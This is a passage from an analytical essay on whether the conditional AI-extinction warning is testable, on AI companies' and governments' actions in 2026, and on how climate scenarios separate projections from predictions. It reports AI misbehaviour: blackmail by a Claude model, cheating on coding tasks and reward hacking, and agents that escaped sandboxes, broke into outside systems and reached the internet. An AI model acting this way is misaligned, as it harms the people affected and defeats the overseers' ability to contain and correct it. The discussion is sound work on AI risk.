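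The commenter's objection works against the phrase "present techniques" but is weaker against "anything remotely like current techniques", which was probably meant to include next year's improvements. But the broader wording needs more support. Experiments on today's language models are fairly good evidence about slightly larger ones, but much weaker evidence about every black box that engineers might invent in the next twenty years. For those, Yudkowsky has to rely on a general argument about training and goals, which his critics think is his weakest point.

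Today's methods might also never produce superintelligence. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I am not an AI extinction cautionista* separates the claim that doom is likely if development continues with modern methods from the claim that doom is likely if those methods produce AGI. Someone who thinks modern methods have a 30% chance of producing AGI, and that doom is 90% likely if they do, would put the risk from continuing with them at 27%, or a little higher if weaker systems are dangerous too. Soares's warning is of the second kind, since it supposes that somebody has already built the machine.

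### Current methods in 2023 and in 2026

"Current methods" is vague even for a single year. In the discussion of another LessWrong post, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, readers argued over what a blogger had meant by RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Strictly, RLHF is one technique, in which people rate a model's answers and engineers train the model to give answers that people rate highly. One participant thought the blogger meant roughly all the methods that companies now use. If the warning is about all of those methods, evidence that RLHF in the strict sense fails would support it only if the other methods fail as well.

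The phrase "current methods" has also changed meaning. In 2023 it mainly referred to chatbots, which engineers trained to predict human text and then adjusted with human ratings. By September 2026 Christiano was describing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, which companies train by reinforcement learning to get as much reward as they can. Someone who took the phrase in 2023 to mean a specific way of training could fairly say companies have already moved to different methods.

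But companies still train large neural networks whose aims they can't specify or fully inspect, which is what worries Soares. If "current methods" means training such networks, the phrase applies to both years.

The change in training may even have made the argument more relevant. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if a mind "is being trained to succeed, it is being trained to want". This applies more to an agent rewarded for finishing difficult tasks than to a chatbot trained to imitate human writing. It also means the friendliness of 2023 chatbots is weaker evidence about 2026 agents than it first appears.

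Soares used almost the same words in 2025 and 2026, although "current" referred to a different year each time. If he repeats them in 2030, they will cover whatever companies are doing by then, so the warning will never go out of date. He could fix this by describing what would count as a sufficiently different method. Yudkowsky's "very white box" is a start, but it is unclear whether it would include a neural network whose aims engineers could read correctly nine times out of ten.

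### The charge that nobody can test the warning

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, and they write that critics accuse the company of work that will destroy the world. This gives them a stake in the argument, though it doesn't make them wrong. They object to Yudkowsky and Soares's case on the grounds that a theory about how neural networks learn should predict something about existing networks, and that a theory which makes predictions only about future superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't ask for an actual unfriendly superintelligence as proof.

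Barnett and colleagues would most naturally take the theory to predict that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. Millions of people use these systems every day, with new tools and in situations absent from the training data, and they rarely if ever catch one doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its aims, because engineers trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might likewise be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

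The analogy is good but omits some of what people know about colleagues. People have long experience of other people, including what they do when they gain power, and nobody trained the colleague specifically to look generous. S.K., a LessWrong user who answered the essay point by point, adds that no known AI model could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying to destroy humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports a similar judgment from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, that today's systems can't make humanity lose control.

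S.K. explains why the absence of plots doesn't refute the warning, but in doing so concedes part of the charge. If weak systems would behave well whether or not the warning is true, their good behaviour can't settle whether it is, and Yudkowsky and Soares need a different kind of evidence.

In the online supplement to their book, they cite six cases as what they would expect if training produces "alien drives", including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these failings are rare and distinctly human, noting that Hitler was a real person. S.K. replies that both GPT-4o and Claude models have shown a fascination with spirals, which is harder to call human. He also argues that human drives would be little comfort, because controlling them could be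 as hard as stopping Germans from supporting the Nazis. His second reply seems better, since the warning requires only that AI have aims its makers didn't intend and can't remove.

The evidence has probably moved somewhat against Barnett and colleagues since they wrote in November 2025. Christiano wrote in September 2026 that recent incidents suggest it is "not just a theoretical possibility" that training for reward could lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks. But Barnett and colleagues had already named reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, as one of the more plausible risks. They expect engineers to find and fix such faults, just as engineers made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The incidents show that the faults exist, but they don't show whether the fixes will keep working.

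*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the arguments for extinction are unfalsifiable and have little empirical evidence behind them, but adds that this "does not mean they're wrong". That is correct, but nobody has tested the claim that superintelligence would be safe either, so the lack of evidence is a good reason to avoid extreme confidence in either direction. The response's author is optimistic about solving alignment step by step, but thinks much of a person's estimate comes from their prior beliefs and how far they trust theory over experiment.

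The book's warning is falsifiable in principle, because it would be false if somebody built superintelligence with current methods and everyone lived. But nobody could record a confirmation, because everyone would be dead.

### If the condition never comes true

A conditional forecast is void if its condition is never met, just as a bookmaker returns the stakes when rain cancels a football match. If humanity reaches 2100 without building superintelligence, a flat prediction that AI would kill everyone by then will have been wrong, but Soares's warning will be void. That outcome wouldn't prove him wrong, nor would it show that a treaty had saved everyone, since the superintelligence might have been harmless.

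This gives people who issue conditional warnings some protection, but they need to earn it by saying in advance what would change their minds. The most useful evidence would come from systems that are stronger than today's but still too weak to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect such systems to be around for a long time, and expect people to use that time to find and correct problems. They compare these systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a story about people who try to enslave dragons, in which the speed at which the dragons grow up makes little difference because the adults will roast their owners anyway.

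Both sides could still make predictions about that period. Evidence for the warning would include engineers training a fault out of one model and finding it again, better hidden, in the next, or models behaving well mainly when they could tell they were being tested. Evidence against it would include engineers predicting a model's aims before training it and confirming them by inspecting the trained model, or capable agents repeatedly passing up real chances to gain power.

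Suppose a researcher gives the warning a 50% chance of being true. She can get evidence about it without anyone building superintelligence, by seeing whether the fixes that work on today's agents keep working through three stronger generations. She thinks the chance that they will is 30% if the warning is true and 90% if it is false. If the fixes hold, her estimate that the warning is true should fall to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.45), or 25%. If they fail, it should rise to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.05), or about 88%.

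Someone who takes the dragon story literally might instead say that the fixes are equally likely to hold whether or not the warning is true, because a superintelligence would be so different from anything that came before. Her estimate would then stay at 50% whether the fixes held or failed, so she couldn't cite the failures of today's models as support for the warning.

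## Whether developers and governments will meet the condition

P(B), the chance that somebody builds superintelligence with current methods by a given date, depends largely on what companies and governments decide. Most of the steps companies took in 2026 to slow AI down merely delayed it by weeks.

### What the companies plan

OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system might fall well short of superintelligence, but it could help to build it. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that those companies think they could be close to automating AI research. The employees saw a real risk that AI would then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control it.

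In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. No law had required Anthropic to keep the pledge, but its removal means Anthropic can continue without adequate safeguards and still follow its own policy if it lacks such a lead.

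Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely. His decision to build therefore depends partly on rejecting warnings like Soares's. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September that the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Amodei's belief is compatible with Hubinger's statement if Amodei expects the company to find a plan while developing AI.

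Companies also have financial reasons to keep developing AI. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest such sale in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The buyers presumably expect growth. However, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

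### The argument from rivals

Soares asks why companies that are so worried about AI don't just stop building it. A common answer is that somebody else would build it anyway. In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

One argument for continuing is that if a careful company stops, careless companies or foreign governments will build superintelligence at about the same time as it would have. Its decision hardly changes whether anyone builds superintelligence, but it does change who builds it. On this view, the careful company should continue because a careful builder is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

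The argument for continuing depends on how much one company's stopping would slow the others, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2040 if it continues, and a 75% chance if it stops. It estimates that superintelligence, once built, would have a 30% chance of causing extinction if the company stays in the lead and a 40% chance if others take the lead. Ignoring all other dangers, the overall risk is 24% if the company continues and 30% if it stops, so it should continue. But if stopping would persuade others to slow down, and the chance that anybody builds superintelligence by 2040 fell to 50%, stopping would lower the overall risk to 20%.

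The argument also fails if careful companies are no safer than careless ones. Someone who thinks the machine would carry a 90% risk no matter who builds it would put the overall risk at 72% if the company continues and 67.5% if it stops. Soares could therefore agree that rivals would probably go ahead and still want every company to stop.

Critics mostly dispute the assumption that rivals' plans are fixed. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence induces others to race. Ian Prasad Philbrick of Slate calls the companies' reasoning a "one-way ratchet toward greater AI risk", according to The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*. If every company continues because it expects somebody else to build superintelligence, each gives the others a reason to continue, and their prediction comes true partly because they believe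 it.

Amodei replies that companies also copy one another's good practices, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This pressure could well spread better testing, but it seems much less likely to spread a decision not to build superintelligence, because that would mean giving up far more than a few recruits.

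The rival Washington fears is China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wants guardrails that let the United States keep its edge, The Week reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But in the same interview he said China was "probably many years behind" in making its own advanced chips. If he is right, and export controls stop China from getting foreign chips, American companies have more room to slow down than people who warn about rivals suggest. Amodei wants both a slower pace at home and continued export controls.

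Competition from rivals can also be a reason to want a law, since a company that would fall behind by stopping alone could stop if everybody else had to. Amodei writes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). OpenAI likewise wants shared standards so that cautious developers aren't at a competitive disadvantage, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

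### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times after its models had escaped environments meant to contain them. In July its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI cited that incident in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, along with early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of OpenAI's scale for cyberattack abilities. The company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

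In September a model in training exploited a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot over the internet, so OpenAI paused training again. It then had teams of its own agents attack its research systems. The agents found ways to escape their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the faults and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

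The eleven-day pause in September makes almost no difference to the chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2050, but it is better evidence of what companies will do under pressure. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. So competition doesn't rule out every pause. Whether a worse accident would lead to a much longer one is unknown.

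OpenAI's changes mostly concern containment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company now trains its most capable models without internet access and plans to continue until it has adequate safeguards. Cutting a model off from the internet doesn't let engineers choose its aims, so this would still count as a current method in Soares's sense. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. This is more relevant to Christiano's condition, which is about how robust alignment is.

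OpenAI has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra from release because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI has already built the model, though. Soares's warning is about building a superintelligence, so a company could meet the condition without releasing one.

Anthropic slowed down in November without an accident to prompt it. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, from November to January. Amodei said the delay of at least six weeks was mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. He will extend it if progress on security disappoints him, but smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new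 frontier model to improve later ones, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He may think Anthropic can wait longer only if its rivals have to wait too.

### What the companies ask for

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. None of them offered to give up superintelligence. Amodei, whose essay prompted the endorsements, wrote that progress would "still seem fast". The employees' letter is even more cautious. Its signatories say the world doesn't yet have the technical and political tools for slowing down, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

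Amodei's proposals of 30 November go further. During the 60 to 90 days, companies could use a much more capable new model for safety work but not to advance the next frontier models. Regulators could also block the training of models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. This rule would merely delay superintelligence if safety research kept up, but would amount to a ban if it never did. Amodei hasn't proposed threshold values, so nobody can yet say which is more likely. He describes what Anthropic is already doing as experiments, not permanent commitments.

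OpenAI proposed limiting how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and raising the limit as safety measures improve. Such a limit still allows someone to build a superintelligence. OpenAI also wrote that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, as quoted in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. That promise covers whether to build one at all, but OpenAI itself would decide whether a given machine was controllable.

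David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a dominant company gets rules written in its favour. Ya Libnan reports that he argues big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of complying, while makers of small custom models can't. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which answers much of this objection. But exempting smaller developers would leave a gap if they could build something dangerous.

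### What governments have done

President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told a summit of Pacific leaders that his government opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", but also said that people had to manage the technology's bad elements carefully. SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general, so when he calls the United States the world leader in superintelligence, he isn't claiming that anybody has built the machine Soares warns about.

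Trump's opposition matters because he can veto a bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house. His government has preferred a voluntary accord, which leading AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls should help companies notice when a model gets into systems it isn't authorized to use, but they don't stop anyone from building a more capable model.

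The United States and China have agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents, and expect to exchange methods for testing models before release. In November, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that no AI should take major military action without human involvement. None of this limits what either country may build, but a treaty that did would first require this kind of contact. The two presidents expect to meet again in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

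Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would ban developing artificial superintelligence by any method, which makes it broader than Soares's condition. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It would also pause other advanced AI work until a new federal department had set safety rules, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Because an American law couldn't stop laboratories abroad, the bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements.

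The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It will expire when that Congress ends in January unless both houses pass it. A later bill might do better, because Republicans lost ground in the November midterms and candidates for 2028 have started to publish their own AI plans. But Ya Libnan reports that by early December, the autumn's warnings had led to no new laws and no real enforcement.

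The plans, pauses and proposals differ in what they could change and in whom they bind:

| Step in 2026 | What it could change | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Timing | Nobody |
| Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause, February | Timing | Nobody |
| Employees' letter, July | Timing, if governments develop the tools | Nobody |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September | Timing, and how it contains models | OpenAI, for as long as it chooses |
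| OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | OpenAI, for as long as it chooses |
| Trump's opposition to new limits, September and November | Building and timing, by making a law less likely | Nobody directly |
| White House accord, September | How companies monitor models | Nobody in law; the signatories volunteered |
| US–China dialogue, September and November | Military use and responses to accidents | The two governments, by political promise |
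| Anthropic's delay, November | Timing, and methods if its alignment work succeeds | Anthropic, for as long as it chooses |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | Timing, and methods if regulators demand better ones | Frontier companies, if Congress passes it |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September | Building at all, and timing | Everyone under US law, if Congress passes it |

### Forecasts of when it might arrive

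Published forecasts give very different dates, partly because they are about different systems. According to The Decoder, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was roughly a 60% chance that an AI would build its successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. In July, the forecast on the site Metaculus for "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a set of language tests, a school exam and a video game, was August 2028. The forecast for a "general" system, which among other things has to assemble a model car, was October 2032. Neither Metaculus definition requires a system to outperform the best humans at nearly everything.

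The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel in April and May 2026 about AGI, which it defined as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most of its members would agree AGI existed by then.

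Someone who held both of the experts' median views would think AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. She would therefore put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%. The overall chance would reach 50% only at a later year, for which the conditional chance was 62.5% (0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50). A headline that gave 2050 as the year experts expect AGI would overstate her confidence.

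Her 40% isn't yet an estimate of P(B), because AGI might not lead to superintelligence by 2050 and engineers might not use current methods. If she gave a 70% chance that superintelligence would follow in time and, if it did, an 80% chance that engineers would use current methods, P(B) would be about 22%. She shouldn't lower this further for pauses or treaties if her dates already allow for them, but she would have to if she started from the AI Impacts survey's date of 2042, which assumes no disruption.

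The institute's dates may also be too late. It has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel answered before the July break-in at Hugging Face and the September calls for a slowdown, events that might have changed some members' expectations about politics.

### Why people disagree about P(B)

Two people can accept all these facts and still give very different values for P(B). One might expect a bigger accident to stop the whole industry for years, since OpenAI has already stopped twice after smaller ones. Another might expect a company that resumed training after eleven days, in a country whose president opposes any limit, to carry on until it succeeds. Some of their disagreement depends on engineering questions, such as whether current methods can produce superintelligence at all, but most of it depends on how voters,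 investors and rival governments will behave.

The Week reports that a Washington Post editorial says the people who work most closely with AI have no special knowledge of machines that don't yet exist, and can't say how "society will adapt to the challenge". The point about society seems right for P(B), which is mainly a question of politics and business, whereas P(D|B) is mainly technical. But employees do know more than outsiders about what their companies intend.

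## How climate science separates projections from predictions

Climate scientists also face a technical question and a political one. Physics determines how much a given amount of emissions warms the planet, but how much people will emit depends on elections, prices and wars. Since the 1980s scientists have mostly kept the two questions apart by assuming several futures for emissions and calculating the warming each would cause.

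They call such a calculation a *projection*. A *prediction*, or forecast, is a claim about what will happen, so predicting the temperature in 2100 also requires judging what people will do until then. RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) makes the distinction because human behaviour is hard to foresee. Fracking, cheap renewable energy and the Paris Agreement, for example, have all changed emissions since the first projections. Detlef van Vuuren of Utrecht University, who has designed many of these assumed futures, or scenarios, says they "are not prediction machines", according to The New Republic.

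### From emissions to degrees

A projection starts with assumptions about what people will do. In the scenario climate modellers now call Medium, governments keep the climate policies they were officially carrying out in 2025 and add no new ones. Modellers enter that assumption, along with others about population, economic growth and technology, into a computer model of energy, land use and the economy, which calculates emissions for each year. Medium's emissions from 2024 to 2100 total 2,814 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (Hausfather 2026, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*).

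A climate model then calculates how much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air, how much extra heat it traps and how far the surface warms. Climate models differ on some of this, including how much carbon the land and oceans will keep absorbing, so scientists run many models, or many versions of one. Hausfather ran the Medium emissions through 841 versions of a simple model, calibrated to match the warming measured so far. The median result for 2100 was 2.9°C above the average for 1850–1900, and 90% of the results fell between 2.2°C and 3.9°C.

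A reader can roughly check that median by hand. Warming has a near-linear relationship with total carbon dioxide emissions, according to the *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that five years of emissions at today's rate, about 200 billion tonnes, add around 0.1°C, so 1,000 billion tonnes add about 0.5°C. The world has already warmed by roughly 1.4°C, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*. Medium's 2,814 billion tonnes therefore give 1.4 + (2.814 × 0.5), or about 2.8°C. The highest scenario, High, has 3,820 billion tonnes, which give 3.3°C, the same as Hausfather's median. The match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out changes in methane and other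 gases.

The range from 2.2°C to 3.9°C covers 90% of the results if governments keep their current policies. A 90% range for warming in 2100 that didn't depend on this assumption would also require a probability for every other course governments might take. Someone who expects governments to abandon their climate policies can accept Hausfather's calculation and still expect more than 2.9°C.

These scenarios are also conditional on climate change itself doing no damage to economies or ecosystems. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, make this assumption partly because other researchers use the scenarios to estimate that damage and would otherwise count it twice. They acknowledge that the assumption matters most for the scenarios with the most warming. A world made much poorer by floods and droughts might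 be unable to keep burning so much fuel.

### What the IPCC claims about each path

The IPCC's sixth assessment used five illustrative emissions paths. On the lowest, emissions fall to net zero around the middle of the century, and the IPCC's best estimate of warming by 2081–2100 was 1.4°C, with a "very likely" range of 1.0°C to 1.8°C. On the highest, SSP5-8.5, emissions roughly double by 2050, and the best estimate was 4.4°C, with a range of 3.3°C to 5.7°C, according to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90% that warming will fall within the range if the world follows that path.

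The IPCC didn't give the probability that the world would follow either path. It remains neutral about the assumptions behind the scenarios, and since at least its sixth assessment it has neither written nor owned them. The full assessment did note that researchers had come to see the highest path as less plausible because of recent changes in the energy industry, but it gave no probability. A newspaper that averaged 1.4°C and 4.4°C and reported that the IPCC expects 2.9°C would have invented a forecast, even though 2.9°C happens to match Hausfather's median for Medium.

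### Should scenarios have probabilities?

In 2000, a team working for the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios and declined to call any more likely than the others. The IPCC's third assessment used them to project between 1.4°C and 5.8°C of warming from 1990 to 2100. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected to the lack of probabilities in *Nature* in 2001. Officials deciding how much to spend on avoiding dangerous warming need to know whether 5.8°C is about as likely as 3°C or far less likely. Schneider argued that if the team gave no probabilities, users would supply their own, and most users knew less about the subject.

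Treating scenarios as equally likely can produce a badly misleading estimate. Suppose, hypothetically, that scientists publish three scenarios, which have a 10%, 40% and 90% chance of leading to more than 3°C of warming. A reader who gives them equal weight will put the overall chance at about 47%. If the scientists then add a fourth scenario, with a 5% chance, because they want to study very rapid emissions cuts, the same reader's figure falls to about 36%, even though nobody has cut emissions or learned anything new about the climate.

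Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the IPCC's scenarios, replied in *Nature* that human choices cannot be treated like physical quantities. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies. Nobody can rerun the twenty-first century to count how often people give up coal. People can also change what they do after reading a forecast, but a forecast doesn't change how much heat carbon dioxide traps.

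Their reply is convincing for probabilities that come from counting repeated events, but people also assign probabilities to one-time events. Bookmakers set odds on elections, for example, and Schneider was asking for the same kind of informed judgment. Deciding whose judgment to use is harder, because an expert on clouds has no special knowledge of the Chinese coal industry.

Scenario designers still mostly side with Grübler and Nakicenovic. Van Vuuren and colleagues mention several recent attempts to calculate the probability of different emissions paths, but give no probabilities themselves because the attempts rely on subjective judgments that other researchers don't widely share. They do require every scenario to be plausible, meaning that its likelihood isn't negligible. They also rank the scenarios roughly, expecting the highest and lowest to be less likely than those in between.

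### How the worst case became "business as usual"

Schneider's fear that users would supply their own probabilities came true with a scenario called RCP8.5. Around 2010 climate modellers needed a new set of emissions paths and didn't have time to write them from scratch. They chose four that covered about 99% of the scenarios already published, as RealClimate explains. The highest is named for its 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. The IPCC's fifth assessment, in 2013, put the warming on this path at 4.3°C.

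RCP8.5 assumed a world without climate policy, and was extreme even among published no-policy scenarios, at roughly the 90th percentile, according to McSweeney and colleagues. But some research papers called it "business as usual", which sounds like what will happen unless people change course. This seemed less strange at the time than it does now, because global emissions had just grown by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%.

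Calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" could lead readers to mistake one of the highest no-policy scenarios for a typical one, or a world without climate policy for the world that people expected. Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, quotes two senior scientists who defended the label, Chris Field and Marcia McNutt. They wrote in 2021 that it was still "100% accurate" to describe RCP8.5 as a business-as-usual path with no climate policies. They stated the condition, but it was already false because many countries had climate policies by then.

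Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters made the best-known criticism of RCP8.5 in *Nature* in January 2020. They argued that it had become increasingly implausible, partly because it required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, and that existing policies pointed to about 3°C of warming. They accepted that researchers could keep studying it but wanted them to label it an unlikely worst case.

Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy replied later that year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within about 1% of RCP8.5, and argued that this path was still the most useful of the four for planning up to 2050. The match mattered because warming depends mainly on total emissions. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match relied on high estimates of land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions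 were already falling behind the path.

The two sides were partly arguing about different periods. A path can fit the emissions of 2005 to 2020 and still require an implausibly large amount of coal in 2080. Later evidence supports Hausfather and Peters, because emissions over the past decade have followed RCP4.5, one of the two middle paths, more closely than RCP8.5. Hausfather has since told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it is reasonable to criticise how often people treated RCP8.5 as business as usual.

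### What replaced RCP8.5

Van Vuuren and colleagues published the newest set of seven scenarios in April 2026. They call the emissions of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent trends in emissions. The new High scenario assumes that governments roll back their climate policies, cooperate less and return to fossil fuels, which they write is clearly not business as usual. The set no longer includes a scenario without climate policy.

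When Hausfather ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple model, the new High scenario led to 3.3°C of warming in 2100, compared with 4.6°C to 4.9°C for the highest scenarios of the previous three generations. But his 90% range for High extends to 4.4°C, and the WCRP, the international research programme behind the scenarios, warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100.

In May 2026 President Trump announced on social media that a UN committee had admitted its RCP8.5 projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues reply that the scenario was never a prediction and that the IPCC had made no such admission. One of the designers, Chris Smith, told them that RCP8.5 wasn't implausible in 2010 but has become so because people slowed the growth of emissions. Pielke, a long-standing critic of the scenario, rejects the claim that cheap renewables and climate policy made it implausible.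 He objects that scientists have published tens of thousands of papers using the high-end scenarios.

Warming under SSP5-8.5 is about 1.7°C higher than under current policies. Hausfather estimates that progress in cutting emissions accounts for around 0.7°C of that difference, and that the remaining 1°C exists because the scenario was never particularly likely. Trump was therefore wrong to call the projection a failed prediction, but a politician who credited emissions cuts with the whole 1.7°C would also be wrong.

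Hausfather can estimate the effect of progress because he can calculate how much warming the avoided path would have caused. If governments banned superintelligence, nobody could estimate the ban's effect in the same way, because people would still disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would have been.

Pielke also writes that implausible scenarios "describe impossible futures", which goes further than van Vuuren and colleagues do. They define an implausible scenario as one with a negligible likelihood, and they add that the real future might fall outside the range of their scenarios.

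### Warming under current policies

A current-policies projection comes between a worst case and a forecast. It assumes that governments carry on with what they are doing, which is more realistic than a world with no climate policy, but it doesn't require anyone to guess the next election. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes such figures every year in its Emissions Gap Report. Último Segundo's *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU* (2026) gives the latest ones, from October 2026:

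| What countries do | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C |
| Keep their "unconditional" pledges | 2.7°C |
| Keep all their pledges | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their long-term net-zero targets | 2.1°C |

The UN calls a pledge unconditional if a country promises to keep it without outside help, such as money from richer countries. The 2.7°C figure is still conditional in the ordinary sense, because it assumes that countries will keep their promises, and they may not.

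News outlets reported different figures from the same UN report. NDTV described the world as on track for 2.6°C of warming, while Último Segundo, a Brazilian news site, said the planet was heading for 2.8°C. Both articles explained their assumptions, but "on track" sounds like a forecast, and NDTV's figure assumes that every country keeps its promises. Even 2.8°C isn't necessarily what anyone expects. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn that Medium, their own current-policies scenario, should not be considered the most likely one.

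An estimate of warming under current policies also changes for several reasons. *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered it from 3.1°C to 2.8°C, and lowered the estimate for pledges from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C. But 0.1°C of the improvement came from changes in method, and the coming US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel another 0.1°C. In 2026 the estimate for pledges rose to 2.6°C. According to NDTV, Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the UN report, attributed the rise to the US withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions. Because UNEP states its assumptions, readers can distinguish changes in policy from changes in method. Nobody can do this with the median answer of AI researchers, which doubled between two surveys.

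### A current-policies figure for AI

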